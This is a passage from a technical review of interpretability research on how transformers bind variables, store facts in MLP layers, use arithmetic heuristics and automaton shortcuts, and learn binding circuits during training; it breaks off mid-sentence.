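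They compared the formula's probabilities $p$ with the model's probabilities $q$ using

$$1 - \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) - \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The formula averaged 0.95. This is the paper's "95% agreement", so it refers to the similarity of two distributions, not to the share of questions on which they give the same answer.

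Putting all the probability on clause $i_P$, as the older view implies, scored only 0.44, while giving every clause the same probability scored 0.50. The older view is partly correct, but it scored lower because the measure penalises misplaced confidence. For example, if the model gives clause $i_P$ a probability of 0.2, a prediction of 1 for that clause scores 0.39.

Removing parts of the formula gave results that match the interventions. Without the lexical term, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.75 for questions about the last item in a clause, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 for questions about the first. Replacing the bell curve with a single spike reduced the average to about 0.85, so the blur is part of the explanation rather than noise. The formula was fitted to outputs averaged over 150 interventions per combination, so it describes the model's average behaviour and could miss a good deal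 about individual prompts.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then inserted filler sentences between the clauses. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same until the input was about ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became even more blurred. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained in the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The researchers suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

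### Is a mixture still binding?

By the definition of variable binding used so far, all three mechanisms count, because each links pie to Ann so that the model can later retrieve Ann through pie. The positional mechanism computes the clause number from where pie is, rather than using a fixed slot. Adding "Joe loves ale" at the front changes the number from 2 to 3, and the answer is still Ann.

A computer reads every memory cell equally well, but in these models the positional mechanism works better for some positions in a list than for others. The models need two other mechanisms to make up for this, so binding looks more like searching a memory with several imperfect cues than like reading from an address.

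The models still search the text in the prompt, and the links they find there can be entirely new, so they are not memory-like learners. The blurring makes their binding less reliable but does not turn it into recall from training. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of the three mechanisms point to the same clause, the model consistently gave the answer from that clause. In ordinary prompts, all three mechanisms agree.

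The experiments do not show whether the models have variables in the full sense or only follow pointers. All the items in a list were different, so no fact replaced an earlier one. A list in which Ann first loves pie and later loves jam would test this. Each question also needed only one lookup, not a chain of them.

### How many pairs a model can keep apart

If positions blur in long lists, models should lose track of bindings as the number of pairs grows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured this in models with up to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a list that paired entities with tasks, then some distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task. Their main measure is the number of pairs at which accuracy falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance.

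For 11 models of at most 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as

$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. The 11 models come from only four families, and the plausible range for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. Accuracy declined gradually rather than collapsing at a certain length.

A coarser measurement on larger models found a less consistent effect of size. The Pythia models, a family from before 2023, crossed the halfway point at between 3 and 6 pairs, with no steady improvement from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 models crossed it at 3 pairs with 0.5 billion parameters, 24 or more with 3 billion, and 16 with 7 billion. Across 29 models, the median was 3 pairs for older models and 16 for newer ones. How developers train newer models may therefore matter as well as size,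 but the comparison can't identify which aspect of training is responsible.

A value of 3 is only weak evidence of binding, because a model could reach 2 without it. Ravulapalli and Chadha set chance at 4%, the accuracy of picking any of the possible tasks at random. A model that remembered which tasks were in the list, but not which entity had which, would do much better. It would always be right with one pair and right half the time with two. Since 50% is just below the halfway point between chance and perfect accuracy, its value would be 2. Values of 16 or 24 are hard to explain without binding. The accuracy figures don't show which mechanism failed when the list got too long.

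### Rules about A and B

Binding pie to Ann links two particular words, but an abstract rule requires roles that any word can fill. Suppose a model reads `jam pie pie` and then has to complete `Pete Ann`. The first three words follow the pattern ABB, where A and B are the roles, so the answer is Ann. If the model reads `jam pie jam` instead, the pattern is ABA and the answer is Pete.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) summarises a three-stage mechanism that Yang and colleagues (2025) found for such problems in pretrained language models. Symbol abstraction heads replace words with roles. At the last word of `jam pie pie`, such a head finds that the word is the same as the second one and marks it as a B. Symbolic induction heads then use the sequence of roles to predict that a B comes next. Retrieval heads turn this B back into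 Ann, the word that fills the role in the current example.

Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small (an early language model with about 124 million parameters) on this kind of problem and found the first stage again. They used pairs of examples that followed different rules but ended in the same word, such as `jam pie pie` and `pie jam pie`. Swapping the output of certain first-layer heads at the third word moved the model's answer towards the other rule. The third word was the same in both examples, so the swap can't have worked by changing that word. Three heads had this effect, and each attended from the third word to the earlier word that matched it.

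In another test, the researchers averaged the third word's vector over many ABA examples and, separately, over many ABB examples. They then took the third word's vector in a new example, subtracted one average and added the other. Each average covers many different words and so carries little information about any one of them, which means it should mostly represent the role. In models trained on enough varied examples, this swap changed nearly all answers to those of the other rule. This is stronger evidence for an abstract role than the attention patterns are.

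The later stages differed from those in pretrained models. Li and Webb found no need for separate induction and retrieval heads. Their models kept the A word and the B word of the unfinished example in different subspaces at the last position, then rotated these subspaces according to the rule, so that the right word ended up where the output layer reads. The evidence for the rotation comes from reading the vectors layer by layer, not from interventions. If this account is right, two transformers can both represent roles but use them through different mechanisms, and a small trained model is an unreliable guide to the details of a large one.

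### Order in images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each into a vector, and a language model processes these vectors along with the words of the question. A picture version of the example would show Pete next to some jam and Ann next to some pie. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, used simpler pictures, such as three coloured squares in a row, and asked the model for the colour of the square to the left or right of a given one.

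The final steps resemble those in text. The researchers swapped the vector at the last position between two pictures with different colours and questions. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, swaps in the first 20 layers changed nothing. Swaps in the next three layers made the model look to the place that the other question asked about, but give the colour of the square there in the current picture. Swaps in later layers made it give the colour from the other picture. So the model first works out a place and then retrieves what is there, much like the positional mechanism for lists. Four other models behaved similarly.

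An object's place in the order comes mainly from the vision encoder. Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output vectors to tell whether a patch belongs to the first, second or third object. It was almost perfect on new pictures. It also gave these labels to patches of empty background, in strips that lined up with the objects. The model uses these strips. Swapping the vectors of just the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the squares together with their strips did. In text, by contrast, earlier studies found order information at a few particular tokens.

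The language model can partly make up for missing order information. The researchers replaced each square's vector with one from a picture where a square of the same colour was alone in the middle, and replaced the background with that of an empty picture. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the squares' vectors in the language model's middle layers now switched the answer, so the model had built its own record of the order there.

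Cui and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes on photographs. They took the directions that their classifier used to recognise places and added them to all the image vectors. This corrected 54% of wrong answers for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters and 40% for a Gemma model with 4 billion, while random directions corrected 13% and 10%. They chose the strength of the change separately for each photograph, which gave the method several chances to produce the right answer. But the gains persisted when they chose the strength on some photographs and tested it on others.

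It is less clear why this works. As Cui and colleagues describe the method, it adds the same vectors to every part of the picture, so the vectors contain no information about which object is on the left. Adding them may help the language model use information that is already there. Directions learned from horizontal arrangements also corrected vertical mistakes almost as well as directions learned from vertical ones (33% against 35%). Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for order, but the added vectors could also have a more general effect on how the model uses the picture.

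### Heads with the right attention pattern

Researchers often look for binding heads by checking where heads attend. A head that attends from "pie" in the question to Ann in the list seems a good candidate. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether such heads produce the answer in three models with about a billion active parameters. One task was almost the same as the running example, but with cities instead of food, as in `Pete lives in Rome. Ann lives in Paris. Ann lives in`.

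Xu picked the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the final word to the correct city, and replaced their outputs with average ones. The same test on five random heads from the same layers served as a control. A further test replaced the outputs of heads that read mainly from the previous token. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | Heads attending to the correct city | Random heads | Previous-token heads |
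|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | +37 | −8 | −6 |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | −27 | +6 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91% | −9 | about −6 | −38 |

In Pythia, disabling any one of the five heads that looked right improved accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Four of them attended mostly to the first token of the input, as attention heads often do when nothing in the input is relevant to them, and only secondarily to the cities. When Xu excluded such heads and picked five others, disabling them reduced accuracy by 16 points. But in OLMo, the same filter would have excluded some heads that helped with the answer.

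Pythia is a weak test case because it was poor at the task to begin with. It scored the correct city above the wrong one on only 73% of prompts, and it often predicted something other than a city. Disabling the five heads did increase the correct city's average lead over the wrong one, so it did more than stop the model from predicting things other than cities. The comparison with random heads is also rough, because the binding results appear to use only one random selection, whereas Xu reports the average of ten for the other tasks.

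In OLMo and OLMoE, disabling previous-token heads did more damage than disabling the heads that read the correct city, which fits the two-step design of induction heads. But previous-token heads are not always important. On a task that asks who received a gift, disabling them lowered Pythia's score by 82 points and raised OLMo's by 6. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who studied what information arrives at the final position, found much the same mixture of mechanisms in all nine of their models. This is compatible with Xu's results, because Xu studied which heads are involved in getting the information there, and different models may do the same lookup with different components.

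### Roles in the readable part of a model

Models also have to represent who does what to whom, to tell "Pete loves Ann" from "Ann loves Pete". In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) asked whether this information is contained in a small subspace of the residual stream that Gurnee and colleagues had identified earlier that year. Researchers can translate the contents of this subspace into words, and Gurnee and colleagues suggested that it holds much of what a model is currently thinking about. Dawlah and colleagues wanted to know if someone reading it could tell whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

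They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied the grammar so that the one who acts did not always come first. They trained a simple classifier to recover the roles from the vector at the end of the sentence. In three models with 12 or 27 billion parameters, the classifier was 98% to 99% accurate on the full vector and 57% to 59% accurate on the readable part. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier did slightly better on a random subspace of the same size as the readable part, with 59% to 64% accuracy.

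The high accuracy on the full vector is less impressive than it seems, because the classifier had trained on other sentences about the same pairs. If the models represented "the one who acts" in the same way for everyone, a classifier that learned this from doctors and teachers should also work for drivers. But when the classifier trained on two pairs and was tested on a third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below guessing, and at the person's name it was 59% to 64%. Although the models clearly keep track of roles, since they answered questions about them with 79% to 99% accuracy, this experiment found little evidence of a role code separate from the particular people, at least not one a simple classifier can find from so few pairs.

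The interventions are harder to interpret. Pushing the vectors along a direction associated with roles changed the answers of two of the three models, but it did not change which person they treated as acting any more than control directions did. This could mean that the direction has nothing to do with binding, or that the interventions were too weak. As a check, Dawlah and colleagues had tried to replace one person with another in the readable part, and this barely changed any model's outputs.

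Removing part of the readable subspace gave a clearer result in one model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Removing the subspace's ten most active directions at the person's name reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. Accuracy on questions about which person fits a description stayed at 92%, and removing a random subspace of the same size did almost no damage. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. The large Gemma is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, and it is more than twice the size of the smaller Gemma, so either difference could explain why its readable subspace matters for binding.

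## Stored associations and shortcuts inside transformers

According to the strongest argument against the binding account, language models can bind, but they mostly recall stored facts and apply many narrow rules. The argument starts from questions like "What is the capital of France?", which a model has to answer from its weights, unlike "Who loves pie?", which it can answer only from the list in its prompt.

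### Facts in MLP layers

An MLP layer can be read as a memory. Without its biases, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is a column of $W_2$. Each hidden unit compares the vector $x$ with its key $k_i$ and adds its value $v_i$ in proportion to the match. Attention also has keys and values, but it computes them afresh from every input, whereas these stay the same once training ends.

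Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied what such keys respond to. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 hidden units in a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each unit most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every unit. A unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to descriptions of TV shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a unit's value favoured most matched the next word in the unit's top-activating text for up to 3.5% of units. That is thousands of times the rate expected by chance, but most units showed no such match.

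The layers also made predictions by adding up many partial matches, rather than by looking up one entry per question. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every unit in it.

### Two facts in one matrix

The simplest model of such storage is a single matrix, a sum of outer products with one product per fact. Smolensky used the same sum to bind fillers to roles, but here training writes it into the weights, where it stays the same for every input. Take two facts, with these vectors for the countries and their capitals:

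$$k_{\text{France}} = (1, 0), \quad k_{\text{Japan}} = (0.8, 0.6), \quad v_{\text{Paris}} = (1, 0), \quad v_{\text{Tokyo}} = (0, 1)$$

The matrix that stores both is

$$W = v_{\text{Paris}}\, k_{\text{France}}^\top + v_{\text{Tokyo}}\, k_{\text{Japan}}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrix by the vector for France gives (1, 0.8). Paris scores 1 and Tokyo scores 0.8, so the answer is right, but by a margin of only 0.2. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) split this margin into a signal, here 1, and cross-talk from other facts, here −0.8. If the two countries' vectors were at right angles, there would be no cross-talk and the margin would be 1.

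A small margin is risky because the attention that delivers the query may mix in information from other words. If the query for France arrives as (0.9, 0.4), Tokyo scores 0.96, higher than Paris at 0.9. Garcia and colleagues saw this effect when they put a fact-storing MLP into a small transformer that had to pick out the relevant token from irrelevant ones. The MLP alone got every fact right once all its margins were above zero, but the whole transformer became reliable only when the margins were clearly larger.

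Keeping all keys at right angles would remove the interference but waste space, since 1,024 dimensions have room for only 1,024 such keys. According to *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), random vectors that overlap slightly allow a memory to store nearly as many facts as it has parameters. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, work out the limit for a single matrix. With random vectors of $d$ dimensions, the largest number $p$ of facts that the best possible matrix can store satisfies

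$$\frac{p \ln p}{d^2} = \frac12$$

when $d$ is very large. For $d = 1{,}024$ this gives about 49,000 facts, or roughly 0.7 bits per weight. The best matrix is not the plain sum of outer products. The plain sum gives some facts a much larger margin than they need and others too little, whereas the best matrix lifts each correct score just above its strongest competitor.

How trained networks arrange their facts is still largely unknown. In 2026, two researchers tested their understanding by writing the weights of a small MLP by hand. The MLP had to store random labels for pairs of tokens, with no rule to learn. Their method assigns each label a set of hidden units and chooses the weights so that all of them are off when that label is correct. Each active unit lowers the score of every label whose set includes it, so the correct label stays at zero and the others usually fall below it. At a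 required accuracy of 90%, the number of facts the handwritten MLP could store grew with model size almost as fast as in trained networks, but trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many. Trained networks also seemed to mark labels with active units rather than inactive ones. Researchers can therefore build a memory that scales similarly without knowing how the trained one works.

There is also a risk of applying the term "memory" too broadly. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, an MLP of the kind used in modern language models equals a sum over stored examples, with each example's output weighted by that example's similarity to the new input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows something similar for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, with the training data as the examples. These results hold whatever the network has learned.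 An MLP that adds numbers on a circle can also be described this way, yet it correctly computes sums that were not in its training data.

Swapping a transformer's parts gives better evidence about where it stores facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes replacing a transformer's fact-storing MLP with one that holds different facts. If the transformer now answers from the new facts, its attention weights were not storing the old ones. Transformers passed this test under certain design restrictions, such as having no residual connections. Garcia and colleagues used the same kind of swap to edit facts, with almost no side effects. Pure factual recall still needs routing, because attention in such a network brings the word "France" to where the MLP can use it. This routing works even for facts that the attention heads never trained with.

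### Attention as a memory of the input

Attention itself has the mathematics of an associative memory. A Hopfield network, introduced in 1982, stores patterns in its weights. Given a damaged pattern, it changes its state step by step until it settles on a stored one. It can hold about $0.14d$ patterns of $d$ components each. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, proposed a version with the update rule

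$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns, $\xi$ is the current state and $\beta$ is a fixed number. This is the attention formula, with $\xi$ as the query and $X$ as both keys and values. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of patterns the network can store grows exponentially with $d$. They also prove that a single update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated, which matters because transformers run each layer only once.

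In attention, $X$ contains the vectors of the current input, not training examples. Any system that binds variables needs a memory of its current input, so having one does not make a transformer a memory-like learner.

The match with Hopfield networks is also incomplete, because the plain Hopfield update rule lacks the separate key and value matrices that binding needs. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) points out that this rule equals an attention head whose projection matrices are identity matrices. Such a head returns the pattern it matched, so a query for `x` returns `x` rather than the 7 that belongs to it.

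Attention can also combine the patterns in its memory rather than retrieve a single one. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained a single attention layer to remove noise from a vector. In one task, each prompt also contained 500 clean vectors, all from an 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space. The best answer is to project the noisy vector onto that subspace and shrink the result to two thirds of its length, which almost never gives one of the 500 vectors. Attention without a softmax learned weights with a combined scale of 0.327, close to the theoretical optimum of 1/3, and ordinary attention did about as well. The subspace changed with every prompt, so the layer was computing its answer from the clean vectors in the prompt. Retrieving any one of them exactly would have given a worse result.

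### Arithmetic by partial rules

Narrow rules are harder to fit into the binding account than stored facts are, because they appear in a task where we might expect a proper algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as `226-68=`. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer, and about 200 hidden units per layer are enough.

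These units followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers could assign 91% of the most important units to such rules. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers. The units' recognisable patterns are better evidence against memorisation than their number. There are far fewer important units than the roughly half a million sums with a total of at most 1,000, but one unit can help to store many facts.

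Rules that can't determine an answer individually can do so together. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 140 to 160, and a third favours numbers ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three. If the rules combine this way for every problem in a range, they form a general method for that range, but the model fails on problems they don't cover.

Later work found more order than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of units for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in a wide range of models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites attention heads that route carries in models with 7 billion parameters. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to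 February. It uses the same 28 MLP units in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer, for all the tasks they tested, which would not happen if it had learned separate rules for each task.

The 28 units still divide into groups that each do part of the sum, tracking the total only modulo 2, 5 or 10, for example. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such parallel calculations are ambiguous in isolation but unambiguous together. This seems to describe these results correctly, and it makes the choice between "algorithm" and "heuristics" partly a matter of terminology. It is still unclear how far the method extends. According to a model in *Close enough?* (2026), errors in additions of about ten digits tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry over the boundary between two digits. Such errors look more like the result of an imprecise general method than of a missing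 rule.

None of this is direct evidence against variable binding. As in *Assign and Add*, looking up a variable's value is a separate step from adding it, so one general lookup mechanism could supply values to many rules that each cover only some cases. The heads in Llama3-8B that copy numbers to the final position are routing information. The evidence does weaken the broader claim that language models execute programs, because a program's operations should work on values of any size.

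### Parity without counting step by step

A network can also get the results of a step-by-step process without taking the steps. The standard examples are finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. An automaton that computes parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd, has the states "even" and "odd" and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. On the input 1 0 1 1 it goes through odd, odd, even, odd, and on an input of 1,000 symbols it takes 1,000 steps.

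A transformer can do this with one attention head and an MLP layer. The head gives equal weight to every position so far, which yields the proportion of ones. Multiplying by the position gives the count, and the MLP then has to tell odd counts from even ones:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportion of ones | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
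| Parity | odd | odd | even | odd |

The network fills in all the columns at the same time. Liu and colleagues (2022) called such methods shortcuts. They showed that shortcuts exist for many automata, because a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes shows that any finite automaton can be broken down into a cascade of very simple ones (recounted in Klein, 2025, *What do Language Models Model?*). Liu and colleagues expect some automata to have no shortcut.

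This kind of shortcut is exact for the counts covered in training, unlike a rule that guesses the number on the first line, but it doesn't extend to larger counts. Each additional 1 changes whether the count is odd or even, so training on counts up to 40 doesn't teach an MLP how to classify 41. An automaton avoids this problem because it needs only its last state and the next symbol. Transformers have also failed to generalise to longer inputs on parity tasks, as we would expect if they learn a shortcut like this.

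Shortcuts can rely on binding. In `a=3; b=a; c=b; d=c; print d`, a network could pass the 3 from `a` to `b` to `c` to `d`, which takes three lookups in a row. It could also look up, for every variable at once, what that variable's source currently refers to. After one round, `b` has the 3, `c` refers to `a`, and `d` refers to `b`. After the second round, `c` and `d` have the 3 too. A chain of 16 such assignments takes four rounds this way instead of 15. Each round is a lookup by name, so a network that skips steps may still be dereferencing variables.

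### Are transformers limited to lists?

Klein cites transformers' shortcuts as part of an argument that they don't process language the way people do. He published it as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument, which is about format, or how a system structures its information. Lists have an order that sets lack, and trees and graphs have more structure than lists. Klein believes cognitive science has shown that human language needs the richer formats, and he argues that transformers support lists at best.

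Klein's evidence comes from two properties of the architecture. Reordering the input vectors of a transformer without a causal mask reorders its outputs in the same way, so word order matters only because the vectors contain information about position. A causal mask stops each position from reading later ones, so the vectors for the first few words stay the same whatever follows. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant", it is a noun. The words that distinguish the two uses come after "fish", so the model can't use them to change its vector for "fish". Klein concludes that later words can't be bound to earlier structures, which seems to rule out building a tree.

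The two properties are real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a link between two words needs to be recorded at only one end. The model can store at "giant" that "fish" is a noun and how the two words are connected, without changing the vector for "fish". Klein concedes that something like this is possible, but objects that later positions would have to carry information about the whole structure so far, and he sees no obvious mechanism for that. But a later position can store a pointer and use attention to read the rest from where it is already stored. The pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in language models do this on a small scale.

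Klein also says that the basic operations create no "privileged partnerships" between vectors. That is true of the fixed weights, which don't favour one position over another. But the attention weights depend on the input, and in `x 7 y 3 x` they connect the last `x` to the 7 and not to the 3. If he means that such a connection is content and not format, his own account of format counts against this, because it says that what matters is which operations a system supports and what they guarantee. Following a textbook, he counts anything as a pair if there are operations that join two items and give each of them back. A model that reads "Ann loves pie" and can answer both "Who loves pie?" and "What does Ann love?" comes close to meeting this condition, and nested pairs are enough to build trees.

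This shows that the architecture permits trees, but not that language models build them when processing a sentence. Because of the mask, a model that misinterprets "fish" has to compensate at every later position that depends on the word.

Klein proposes instead that a transformer emulates an automaton that could have produced its training text. But for inputs of limited length, an automaton can describe any deterministic system, including one with variables. Twelve variables that each hold one of 59 numbers have $59^{12}$ possible states, or about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$. A network could not learn that many states one by one, but it could represent any of them with twelve bindings. If a transformer successfully emulates such an automaton, it likely does so through variable binding.

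### Recall, rules and binding in one network

The different mechanisms can exist side by side, and one can even be made out of another. In *Assign and Add*, the matrix that matches names is, on the theoretical analysis, a sum of outer products that associates each of the familiar names with itself. These associations come from training and stay fixed, while the numbers they lead to come from the input. Heuristics can also outlast the learning of something better, as one does in Wu and colleagues' model. The useful question is therefore which mechanism determines a given answer, and interventions can help to decide that:

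- If a stored fact determines the answer, replacing the MLP that holds it should change the answer, and blocking attention to other mentions of the answer in the prompt should not.
- If narrow rules do the work, switching off the units for one rule should cause errors on the problems that rule covers and few others. Nikankin and colleagues ran this kind of comparison.
- If the network computes parity by counting, the final position reads the symbols directly. Swapping the parity recorded halfway through the input should then change nothing, whereas in a network that goes step by step it should flip every later answer.
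- If the network binds variables, swapping the vector that links a name to a number should change the answer to the new number, and the same swap should work for every name and number.

These mechanisms can also compete. For example, a user may tell the model that Rome is the capital of France in a certain story, then ask for the capital. The MLP layers favour Paris and the lookup favours Rome. The answer shows which had more influence for that prompt, but a model that outputs Paris may still have bound Rome to France correctly.

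## How gradient descent arrives at binding circuits

Shortcuts, stored associations and lookups also compete during training. Wu and colleagues recorded this competition in the most detail, by saving copies of their model as it learned to run 17-line programs. The model has 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. It went through its training programs 15 times, in about 105,000 steps.

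For the first 800 steps, the model learned little except that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, against 10% for a random guess. Within a few hundred more steps, accuracy jumped to 56%, because the model had learned to answer with the number on line 1 or, if line 2 had one, the number on line 2. It was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Accuracy then stayed at 56% for more than 12,000 steps. Around step 14,000 it began a second jump, to 99%, and it was above 99.9% by the end of training. Five more runs from different random starting weights went through the same three phases at similar times.

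### The route of a number

Wu and colleagues traced the final model with interchange interventions, using source programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. In the program `b=8; q=b; z=q`, followed by a query for `z`, the 8 moves to the `b` on the right of the second assignment, then to the `q` on the right of the third, then to the `z` in the query, and finally to the colon after it, where the model gives its answer.

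The first link in this route depends mainly on head 6.5 (head 5 of layer 6) and less on head 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry the second and third links, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 deliver the number to the colon. Head 8.3 works on both the second and third links, so the model seems to represent a value similarly at different points in the chain.

Numbers and names occupy different parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues reduced its 512 dimensions to 256 and used simple classifiers to find the 10 most informative about the number on a line and the 26 most informative about the variable's name. Swapping only the number dimensions had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name dimensions did 87% of the time. This is good evidence for binding because it shows that the name and number in a pair can change separately.

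Another classifier predicted the values of all variables from the vector at the end of a line, and got at most 31% of the assigned variables right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the relevant bindings. But no position before the last line has access to the query, so the model can't determine in advance which bindings will be relevant. More likely, it computes each assignment and stores the result on that line, so no single vector contains all the bindings.

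In programs with chains of four, the swaps stop having any effect after the second link, although the model still answers correctly. The number must therefore reach the end by some route that the swaps miss. For example, the model may keep copies of the number at several positions, so replacing one changes little.

The model also did well on chains of up to 13 when the answer was not on the first two lines. The longest chains are weaker evidence, though, because a model could often get them right without following any links. If the programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 that starts below line 2 leaves room for only one other assignment there. About 70% of assignments refer to a variable rather than a number, so the answer is usually the only number below line 2. A model that picked a number from those lines at random would be right about 85% of the time. Chains of six or seven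 are a better test because they leave room for more distractors.

### A shortcut that stays

The model kept its first shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, it still sends the number directly to the final colon in the first layer, without following the chain. Swapping the vector there changed the answer over 80% of the time throughout training. When the answer is elsewhere, the general mechanism overrides the shortcut. The line-2 rule mattered only early in training.

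Because the model keeps the shortcut, it fails on some very short programs that its general mechanism could presumably handle. Wu and colleagues tested it on programs of 2 to 25 lines. It did well when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Recombination did not cause similar problems, as a model trained without 10% of the combinations of variables and numbers learned just as well as the original.

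### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

We should expect long plateaus in the loss when the parts of a mechanism are useless on their own. In an induction head, the later head searches the records of previous tokens that the earlier head writes. Improving either head while the other is missing leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradients for both are close to zero.

A model with only two weights shows the same effect. Let $a$ be the strength of the recording part and $b$ the strength of the searching part, and suppose the mechanism works only as well as their product:

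$$L = \tfrac12 (1 - ab)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -b\,(1 - ab)$$

The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and vice versa. If both start at zero, neither ever moves. If both start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.001, training goes like this:

| Step | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
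| Loss | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Both weights grow steadily from the start, by about 0.1% per step, but for the first 3,000 steps their product is too small to reduce the loss much. For a mechanism with a single part, the loss $\frac12(1-a)^2$ would fall from 0.49 to 0.07 in the first 1,000 steps. This is one reason why models tend to learn simple shortcuts first.

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form in language models during a short stretch of training, when the models also get much better at using earlier text. Induction heads form only if the training text contains repetition, because they reduce the loss only where an earlier pattern recurs. In the two-weight model, if only one token in ten can benefit, the gradients are a tenth as large and the plateau lasts ten times as long.

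The repeated patterns also have to vary from one input to the next, or the network could store them in its weights. Too little variety can also allow shortcuts. Wu and colleagues found that models could solve the task without binding in early experiments with fewer distractors, shorter chains or variables chosen uniformly at random. Soni and colleagues' networks likewise learned to select a register only when the symbols did not indicate which one to use.

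The most extreme plateaus occur when no part of the solution helps on its own. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, trained transformers to compute the parity of three hidden bits in a string of 10, 15 or 20 random bits. Knowing two of the three bits gives no information about the parity. The networks' accuracy stayed at chance for a while, then abruptly became perfect. Theory suggests that this problem requires something like an exhaustive search, and Edelman and colleagues leave open why gradient descent succeeds.

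A plateau can be shorter if some parts of the circuit are useful before the rest exist. In *Assign and Add*, the model could already add when it began to look up variables, so every number it retrieved reduced the loss immediately.

### What the first updates learn

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calculates what gradient descent does in the first steps of training on ordinary text. Its theoretical model has attention but no MLP layers, and its vectors have one component for each word in the vocabulary. All weights start at or very near zero, so at first the model gives every word the same probability. The calculation goes through the weight matrices in the order they can begin to learn.

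1. The output matrix turns the vector at each position into a prediction. Its first update depends on how often word $j$ follows word $i$, compared with a uniform guess over a vocabulary of $|V|$ words:

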